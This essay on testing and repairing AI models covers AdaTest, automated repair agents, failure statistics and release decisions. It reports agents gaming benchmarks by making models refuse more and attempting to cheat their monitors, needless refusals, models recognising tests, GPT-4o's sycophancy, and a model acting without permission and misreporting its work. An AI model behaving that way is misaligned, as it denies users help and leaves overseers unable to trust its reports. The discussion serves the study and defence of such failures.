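| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, outside (PAWS) | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
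| Sentiment, outside (DynaSent) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The two repairs look equally good on the ordinary duplicate questions. On PAWS, the CheckList repair lowered the model's score by more than 11 points, while the AdaTest repair raised it by more than nine. A team that checked only its usual accuracy score would not have noticed the difference. Even the better PAWS score, 53.8%, is poor, because it is only slightly better than random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

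Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that AdaTest may have introduced bugs that neither the CheckList tests nor the outside datasets could catch. The "more British" shortcut was one such bug, because no CheckList topic covered it. The 20% threshold is also lenient. A "fixed" topic could still fail on almost one sentence in five, which would be unacceptable if the topic were a child's dose.

### Three hours with a task detector

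The debugging loop also helped the product team whose model handled "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently. According to Microsoft, the team had spent three months on the model, testing it with CheckList and using GPT-3 to write extra training data for the bugs they found. One of the developers then spent about three hours using AdaTest's debugging loop.

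The first repairs overcorrected here too. The model had been missing tasks written in the passive voice, such as "the experiment will be run next week". After training on such sentences, it also flagged "the event will be attended by the dean", which contains no task. AdaTest revealed the new mistake, and the developer fixed it in the next round.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared the versions on two new datasets from sources that the team had not used for training. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real tasks that it finds):

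F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The team's GPT-3 data produced scores of 65.6 and 66.0 out of 100. With the AdaTest data, the scores were 77.3 and 76.5. A model would score about 77 if it found 80% of the tasks and 75% of its flags were correct.

This result comes from one team and one developer, and nobody spent the same three hours on the old method for comparison. But the team had already spent three months with that method, and both methods used GPT-3 to write sentences, so the most plausible explanation for the difference is that the developer kept retesting. The team concluded that its earlier GPT-3 data had almost certainly taught the model similar shortcuts.

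### Choosing a fix

Ribeiro and Lundberg could retrain their classifiers quickly. A team that builds on a large commercial model has options besides retraining, and one of them may be better. Suppose the medicines chatbot sometimes gives an adult dose when a parent asks about a child.

The quickest fix is to change the prompt, for example by telling the chatbot to ask for the child's age and weight first. The team can make or undo this change in an afternoon. But the instruction is included in every conversation, so the chatbot may ask for a child's age and weight even when the question isn't about a child. It may also sometimes ignore the instruction. Small changes in wording can have large effects, as Zhang found with grading prompts, so after changing the prompt the team should retest the whole product, including the parts that worked.

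Fine-tuning may help when the model doesn't follow instructions reliably, but it can also change behaviour unrelated to the original problem. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested a related repair, which alters a model's internal activity while it writes. The repair pushed Llama 3 8B away from a pattern of activity that accompanied false answers. At the strongest setting, the model's accuracy on a truthfulness test rose from 14.4% to 26.1%. But its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 74.8% on one benchmark and from 0.3% to 66.5% on another.

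Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to parts of the model involved in both false answers and refusals. A weaker repair raised accuracy by about one point and harmful compliance to between 2% and 3%, so the damage depended heavily on the repair's strength. Llama 3 8B is a small, older model, and few teams would choose the strongest setting after testing it for harm. But a team that repeated only its truthfulness tests would have chosen that setting.

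Fine-tuning on a narrow task can do similar damage. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on seemingly harmless code began to misbehave in ways the training data never showed. This happened late in training, and stopping earlier avoided it without reducing performance on the task. Teams can therefore save several versions during training and test each one, not just the last.

A team that trains its chatbot to be more careful risks making it refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download. When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to respond in case it caused offence. This closely resembles the error of the classifier that rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. Llama 3.1 8B, the model's successor, refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.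 Some of those refusals may be due to mislabelled statements in ToxiGen, the source of the prompts, but the message about being proud to be Jewish was plainly harmless.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to refuse some harmless requests to be safe. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89, across 32 systems, between a model's safety score and its rate of needless refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. The two results come from different sets of models and different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. In the second study, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Because a model can do well or badly on both, a team has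 to measure both needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests.

Correcting needless refusals can weaken necessary ones, because training a model to answer harmless prompts that it used to refuse can teach it to refuse less in general (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026). *EmoRSS* (2026) reports a repair for models that refuse harmless requests because the user sounds upset. After the repair, compliance with harmful requests stayed the same in a Llama model but rose from 0.52% to 2.08% in a Qwen model. The researchers also counted replies that sympathised with the user without answering the question. The refusal rate doesn't include these replies, so it understated how often the models failed to help. For the Llama model, the number of real answers to 128 harmless requests rose from 98 to 112.

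Adding a filter doesn't require retraining the model, and the filter can catch failures that a repair missed. For example, it could block any reply that recommends more than the maximum dose for a child. But filters can also block good replies, and users may find a mistaken block harder to get around than a mistaken refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that models that had refused requests for usable instructions nearly always answered when the requests were rewritten to ask only for an explanation of the topic. Jordan counted blocks by the providers' filters separately, because nothing said in the conversation can lift them.

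The team can also restrict the feature, so that the chatbot gives no doses for children and sends parents to a pharmacist. This works even if nobody understands the cause of the failure, but people with reasonable questions no longer get answers. Meta's revised rules, for example, kept accurate information about contraception from teenagers who wanted it. The most drastic choice is to withdraw the product. That makes sense when the failure is severe and the team can't tell how far it extends, though some parents will then ask a general chatbot that nobody has tested on children's medicines.

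If a model gets a child's medicine dose wrong, it is probably safest to restrict the feature immediately, work on the prompt or the model while it is restricted, and lift the restriction only when a new search finds no serious failures. Changing the prompt is enough for a chatbot whose replies are too long.

### Automated repair

Software can now run most of this loop without a person. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias, with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study from Anthropic, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to repair ten kinds of failure.

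The researchers chose ten failures that were widely studied and likely to occur in a product. They included deception, invented facts, social bias, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, saw the scores and tried again. A second model checked the code before it ran, to prevent the agents from training on the benchmarks or copying answers from a stronger model.

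Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect score. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on one benchmark alone. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, and kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

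According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap and improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also reduced almost all the failures in conversations run by Petri, which the agents had not optimised for in these experiments.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%.

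But the people never saw how their methods performed, so they could not revise them. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and reported the best one, so their results also benefit from luck. AdaTest's first repairs often went wrong too, and Ribeiro and Lundberg needed several rounds to correct them. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore come from retesting. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, but they think it supports having people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

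In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But all the agents had read the same human research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique.

The study also produced a new version of the immigration shortcut. When the researchers scored agents on a single jailbreak benchmark, the agents found they could improve the score by making the model refuse more requests. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for needless refusals had closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for the methods they accepted. A few models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. Agents that worked on a single benchmark also produced repairs that barely helped on others. One repair closed 70.9% of the gap on its own test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in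 text a model processes), but it closed only 2% on a second test and made the model worse on a third.

### What people still have to decide

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper omits this phrase and refers, more cautiously and accurately, to benchmarks specified in advance. People wrote the benchmarks, and before accepting each one the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 replies to check that the answers were right and that the benchmark measured the intended behaviour. If they had accepted a faulty benchmark, the agents would have worked just as hard to improve its score.

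People also have to notice failures that have no benchmark yet. A pharmacist who sees the chatbot leave out a warning can describe the problem, and an agent can then help to fix it, but the agents in this study could not start until someone had built a way to measure the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research results are hard to check, automated work may look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. People would then be wrongly confident that the model was safe.

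Someone also has to check whether the agents cheat. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that an agent more determined to cheat might hide it better.

Finally, people have to decide how much a repair may weaken a model's other abilities. The paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the automatic check passed it, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every case. A company might accept that loss in a chatbot that recommends films, but in the medicines chatbot, which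 has to follow the instruction to ask for a child's age and weight, it could bring back the wrong doses.

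## What a clean test report says about risk

Suppose the team has repaired the medicines chatbot, asked it 1,000 new questions and found no wrong doses. These tests can't show that the chatbot will never get a dose wrong in use, but the team can use them to work out how high the error rate might still be.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

Surgeons faced the same question when keyhole surgery spread and some reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than about 30, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

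The formula comes from the chance of a lucky run. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
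|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The chatbot may never fail, but after 1,000 clean tests the team can't rule out that it gets nearly 3,000 doses wrong a day. Lowering the upper limit on its failure rate to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests. A single failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

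The rule assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of wrong doses, no flags in 1,000 replies gives a limit of 3/(0.8 × 1,000), or about 0.38%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 replies came from 100 questions asked ten times each. If the chatbot's mistakes depend entirely on the question, the team has in effect run only 100 trials, and the limit is 3%. Repetition still helps find failures that appear only occasionally. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues that the usual one to three runs per prompt hide such failures, but warns that repeated replies may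 be correlated, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

Finally, the team has to count its attempts. A chatbot that gets 0.3% of doses wrong will pass one in 20 batches of 1,000 by luck. If the team makes 20 small changes that don't help and tests each with a fresh batch, there is a 64% chance that at least one batch will be clean. A report that mentions only the clean batch is misleading, even though its count is correct.

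### Forecasting beyond the size of the test

Few teams can grade 300,000 replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. The researchers tried to predict rare failures from a small test.

Their method measures how close each query comes to causing a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of complying, and one test would almost certainly miss this. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance, p, for every query in a test set and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rose in a roughly straight line as the number of queries grew:

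score of the worst query among n ≈ A + B × ln n.

They fitted A and B to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extended the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were that close, and 34% of all forecasts for that query were too low. This is accurate enough to warn a team that a problem is likely, but not to certify that a product is safe. Each forecast also rests on only ten of the test queries, so a different test set could change it. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those in use, which the researchers could guarantee because a model wrote both sets.

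### Failures found by searching

The team can't apply the rule of three to tests that someone chose because they looked likely to fail. A tester who collects 40 failures in an afternoon with AdaTest has shown that the failures exist, but customers may rarely write those sentences. A search that finds nothing is equally hard to interpret, because the tester may have tried the wrong inputs.

In CheckList's tests, for example, Microsoft's sentiment classifier got 4% wrong on a set of short sentences with strongly positive or negative adjectives, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary". It got none wrong on a set of positive statements with a negation. But when Ribeiro and Lundberg later had people test the same classifier on the same topics, the participants found many failures. The classifier rated "Everything was freaking sensational" as negative and "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive.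 It handled "I really liked this place" correctly, but rated "I really like this place" as neutral.

The 0% applied only to sentences built like the ones in that set. On other sets of negated sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, the same classifier got 18.8% wrong for sentences like "The food is not poor", and 98.4% wrong for sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Its failure rate on negation therefore depends heavily on the template. To find the rate that matters to an airline, someone would have to test the classifier on a random sample of what the airline's customers write.

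OpenAI has compared searching with sampling on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check their predictions. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

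They also made predictions from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases, 92% of predictions from the random sample were right about whether it would rise or fall, compared with 54% of those from the Challenging Prompts, which is barely better than chance. A model can improve on prompts that made earlier models misbehave without improving on what most people ask.

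For GPT-5.4, however, the sample was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was better mainly for misbehaviour whose rate had changed a lot, in 8 of 11 such cases. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the researchers wrote down their hypotheses in advance and reported the one that failed.

Random sampling mostly misses rare failures, so it doesn't replace searching for them. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. A team needs a random sample to estimate how often common failures happen, and a deliberate search to look for the worst ones. It should report the two results separately, because a combined failure rate wouldn't describe any real group of users.

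### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A team can repair the failures it knows about, so it may worry more about new ones. I. J. Good asked a similar question in 1953: how likely is the next animal in a survey to belong to a species not yet recorded? A simple estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals. If 40 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the next session has about a 4% chance of producing a new kind.

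Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a version that lets a team check the result after every session and stop when it is satisfied. The method works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit u, such as 10%. Each session multiplies the gambler's money by

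1 + λ × (u − z),

where z is 1 if the session produced a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With u at 10% and λ at 0.5, an uneventful session multiplies the money by 1.05 and a new kind of failure multiplies it by 0.55.

If the true chance is 10% or more, the odds don't favour the gambler, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If it does reach 20 dollars, the team can stop testing with 95% confidence that the true chance is below 10%. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times so that the many early discoveries don't ruin the gambler.

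Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a weak guarantee, since one session in 11 could still produce a new kind of failure. The result also depends on how finely the team divides its failures. A model sorted them into 538 kinds, and the researchers would have needed fewer sessions with fewer, broader kinds. The method also counts a badly named file and a deleted database equally if both are new kinds of failure.

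### Weighing failures by severity

Suppose a product has a mild failure in 2% of uses and a severe one in 0.01%. For the medicines chatbot, the mild failure might be a confusing reply that the user has to ask about again, and the severe one a dangerous dose for a child. Give the mild failure a cost of 1 and the severe failure a cost of 1,000. The expected harm per use is then

0.02 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.12.

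| | Failure rate | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 2.01% | 0.12 |
| Mild failures halved | 1.01% | 0.11 |
| Severe failures halved | 2.005% | 0.07 |

Halving the mild failures nearly halves the failure rate but reduces expected harm by only 8%, while halving the severe failures reduces expected harm by 42% but barely changes the failure rate. A team that judges its work by the overall failure rate will therefore prefer to fix the mild failures, even though fixing the severe ones would prevent more harm.

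Ordinary testing makes this worse because it mostly measures mild failures. In 1,000 random tests, the team should expect about 20 mild failures and has a 90% chance of seeing no severe ones. If it sees none, severe failures could still occur in up to 0.3% of uses, by the rule of three. At 1,000 units of harm each, the expected harm would be 3 units per use, 25 times the true total in this example.

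The weight given to each failure is a value judgement. If a severe failure counts as 100 instead of 1,000, halving the mild failures reduces expected harm by a third, from 0.03 to 0.02, and becomes the better repair. Parents might give a wrong dose much more weight than the company would. The team should therefore report the rate for each level of severity as well as the total, so that readers can apply their own weights. Li and colleagues add that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if the harm could be unlimited, because a team can always miss a sufficiently rare event.

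### How use differs from testing

All these calculations assume that use resembles the test, but what users ask may change. If the team tested the medicines chatbot on questions from August, it will have seen few of the flu questions parents ask in January. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. They suggest testing on the most recent conversations.

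Even recent records may leave out some users and some kinds of conversation. OpenAI's sample excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. A pharmacy that excluded attached files would never test its chatbot on a photograph of a medicine label, which a worried parent might well send.

A new product has no records, so its developers have to use trial users or public data. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data. Public data therefore gave a useful rough estimate for a general chatbot but would probably be less useful for a specialised one.

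Long conversations give a model more chances to fail. If a team tests single replies and finds that at most 0.3% fail, a conversation with 20 replies could contain a failure up to about 6% of the time, assuming that the replies fail independently. They may not, since a chatbot that misunderstands a child's age in its second reply will probably repeat the mistake. OpenAI's simulation tested only the next reply in each conversation. The researchers say that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but a team whose users talk to the product for an hour should check whether that holds for its own product.

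Agents are harder to test because they act on other systems. A team can't run an untested agent on a live database, since the test might cause the damage the team wants to predict. But a substitute can behave differently from the live system. OpenAI's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product.

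To narrow this gap, OpenAI had a model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from the same tools and read-only network services. Another model then had to pick out the real run from a real and a simulated one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without these aids and 49.5% of the time when it was made with them, about what random guessing would give. This is impressive, but a simulation can look realistic and still be wrong about a rare and damaging event.

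The target model may also recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six openly available models differs between test prompts and ordinary ones.

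Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. In OpenAI's study, a model labelled at least 98.9% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones when they began with real users' messages. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a team should check its own tests this way and rewrite those the model recognises.

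### When a test is exhausted

A test is exhausted when nearly every model passes it, because it can no longer show which model is safer. If one chatbot fails on 0.05% of prompts and another on 0.0005%, the first has a 61% chance of a perfect score on a test of 1,000 prompts, and the second has a 99.5% chance. Both companies will probably report no failures, although the first chatbot fails 100 times as often.

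Microsoft's classifier had a 0% failure rate on CheckList's set of negated positive sentences, so the set could not show any further improvement, yet people could still find failures on the same topic within minutes. Broadwater reports a similar problem with newer text generators. Models with similar scores on a shallow safety test had substantially different failure rates when Broadwater ran the same prompts many times. Those rates count gibberish as well as harmful replies, so they don't measure danger alone.

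A test can also stop being informative if a team repeatedly uses it to choose repairs. The old test is still worth running to catch faults that return. When the team switches to a harder test, it should run both the old and the new model on it. Otherwise readers will see the failure rate jump and think the product has got worse.

### What the report should contain

A report of "1,000 tests, no failures" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to estimate risk. In a useful report on the medicines chatbot, the team would state that it drew 3,000 questions at random from those parents sent in September, and that the chatbot answered each one once. The team would also state that this was the first batch it had tried since the last repair, or how many earlier batches had failed.

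It would then describe the grading. If a pharmacist read every reply and found no dose above the maximum, the team can be 95% confident that such doses occur in fewer than one in 1,000 questions of this kind, provided the pharmacist missed none. If a model did the grading, readers need its error rates and the exact prompt it was given. Milder failures belong on a separate line. If 11 replies left out the advice to see a doctor, the true rate of that failure is probably between 0.2% and 0.7%.

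The report should describe the deliberate search in its own paragraph, giving the hours spent, the methods used and the worst failure found, but no percentage. It should also include a forecast that someone can check after release with the same grader, as OpenAI did. It should end with a list of what nobody tested, which for this chatbot might include photographs, conversations of more than five messages, languages other than English, and questions parents would ask only in winter.

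## Deciding on release, and treating the tool as a complete safeguard

However thorough the report on the medicines chatbot is, someone still has to decide whether parents may use it. Critics of testing tools worry that a company will let a good report make this decision. Their argument has four steps:

1. A tool measures what someone told it to measure.
2. Its output looks complete.
3. Organisations reward the result they can see.
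4. People therefore put less effort into the work that no tool does, such as questioning the specification or listening to users.

### How far the evidence supports the critique

The first step is true almost by definition, for human testers as well as for software. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. In some exercises, testers with limited time kept provoking the same kind of harmful reply because it was easy to get, so risks that took longer to explore may have gone untested.

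Of the 104 papers, 69 also dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues thought everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data. They consider this the wrong balance. That is debatable, since contested harms also need testing and some of the cases they treat as clear depend on context. For example, they say a model should never write a phishing email, but a company might want one to train its staff. Still, a developer who built a test suite from this research would have far more tests for contested harms than for widely recognised ones.

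*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the second step. A fairness toolkit compares a model's results across groups, as a fairness dashboard does, but it also includes methods for reducing the differences. In 2022 the researchers watched 30 machine-learning practitioners work out whether a hospital could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty already knew one of two popular toolkits, Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, had a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task about the use of medical services.

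Twelve of the 30 people ran every measure the toolkit offered without asking what the measures meant, and accepted the model once certain figures, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good enough. One said that "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it". Six of the ten newcomers to fairness work did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. These toolkits are for models that predict a category or a number, so the result applies to chatbots only by analogy.

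What the participants said about their employers gives some support to the third step. Many organisations set no requirements about harm, and several participants investigated harms as volunteer work. One called fairness "just a small checkbox" for many companies. Participants could document a harm, but whoever had requested the model made the final decision about using it.

Feffer and colleagues found that all six red-teaming exercises revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Those decisions may still have been right, because the companies may have fixed the problems, but they often published too little about their fixes for outsiders to tell. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could turn into "approval-stamping". A company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest. Outside testers might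 recommend it, but they usually have no power to enforce it.

The fourth step has the weakest support. Balayn's newcomers did not naturally think about fairness before the tutorial, but afterwards they compared measures, weighed fairness against accuracy and suggested remedies. The researchers saw no sign that the toolkits made people more or less attentive to questions about other harms, such as whether a hospital should be making these predictions at all.

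This is weak evidence against the idea that tools displace other work. The newcomers had paid little attention to harm before, so the toolkit had little to displace. A two-hour session also can't show what happens after someone has reported the same figures to a manager for two years. The interviewers asked about harms, which may have counteracted any narrowing. One participant said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

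Other evidence is mixed. Every model in the six red-teaming exercises had also been evaluated in other ways, so red teaming had not replaced those evaluations. But Balayn and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners often redefined their task inappropriately to suit the toolkit. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) found that practitioners also needed help putting fairness problems in context and discussing them with non-technical colleagues. To settle the question, someone would have to follow similar teams with and without a tool for a year or more and record how much time they spent on everything else.

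### Replies to the critique

Toolmakers can reply that they never claimed to offer a complete safeguard. Ribeiro and Lundberg designed AdaTest to include repeated testing by a person, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current red teaming. One of Balayn's participants had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, and remembered the developer warning that the code would not help people who didn't understand what they were doing. The makers have been honest, but users may not read the warnings. Fairlearn already contains some, and Balayn and colleagues note that practitioners do not always seem to take them into account.

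Newer critics mostly want testing to continue and to cover more. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming "only a small part of a more complete set of tools" and objects that current efforts concentrate on technical weaknesses in models. In a 2025 conference talk reported by InfoQ, Katharine Jarmul listed one-time red teaming among five myths about AI security. She wants red teaming to continue alongside monitoring and other tests because attackers keep finding new methods and developers keep changing their products.

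Another reply is that an imperfect test is better than none. Whether this is true depends on what happens to the other checks. Suppose pharmacists who review each new version of the medicines chatbot would notice 60% of its serious faults. The team adds a tool that finds 50%, and whether the tool finds a fault has nothing to do with whether the pharmacists do. Together they find

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%.

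If the pharmacists trust the tool, become careless and notice only 30% of the faults, the total found falls to 65%, which is still better than before. The tool makes things worse only if the pharmacists notice fewer than 20%, most likely because the company has stopped asking them. But if the tool finds only faults that the pharmacists would have noticed anyway, it adds nothing, and any drop in their attention makes the product less safe.

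Defenders of the tools can also blame the way people use them. Balayn's results partly support this. Experienced participants were less likely to take a toolkit at face value, and the researchers saw no notable difference between the two toolkits in how people thought about harms. But the groups were small and differed in more than experience. The most critical participants had often learned about fairness by talking to researchers or to colleagues from other fields. A company that gives an untrained developer a tool, a deadline and a form to complete can expect the developer to misuse the tool, and most of the blame belongs to the company.

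### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

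The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Expert testers talked to the model too, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

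OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its specification discouraged the behaviour and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. OpenAI needed to know whether the answers were good for users, but a model trained to earn approval will probably do well in the test even if its advice is bad.

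OpenAI says it had to choose between the good results and the testers' subjective impressions, and that it launched because users had responded well. It calls this decision "the wrong call" and does not name the people who made it. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

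Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to the people who had to decide. It points out that models often seem odd, that it is hard to say what is wrong with them, and that a release team sees something like hundreds of other signals. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If this happened often, stopping a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would block many harmless updates.

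OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and asked the testers to write prompts to test for whatever made them uneasy. A tester who thinks a model is too agreeable can write 50 messages in which people describe bad plans, then count how many of the plans the old and new versions each praise. A test generator is useful for this kind of task once a person has noticed what to test.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It also said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a human impression and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to publish known limitations even for small updates, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier.

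### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for long tasks with little supervision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, an improvement OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions.

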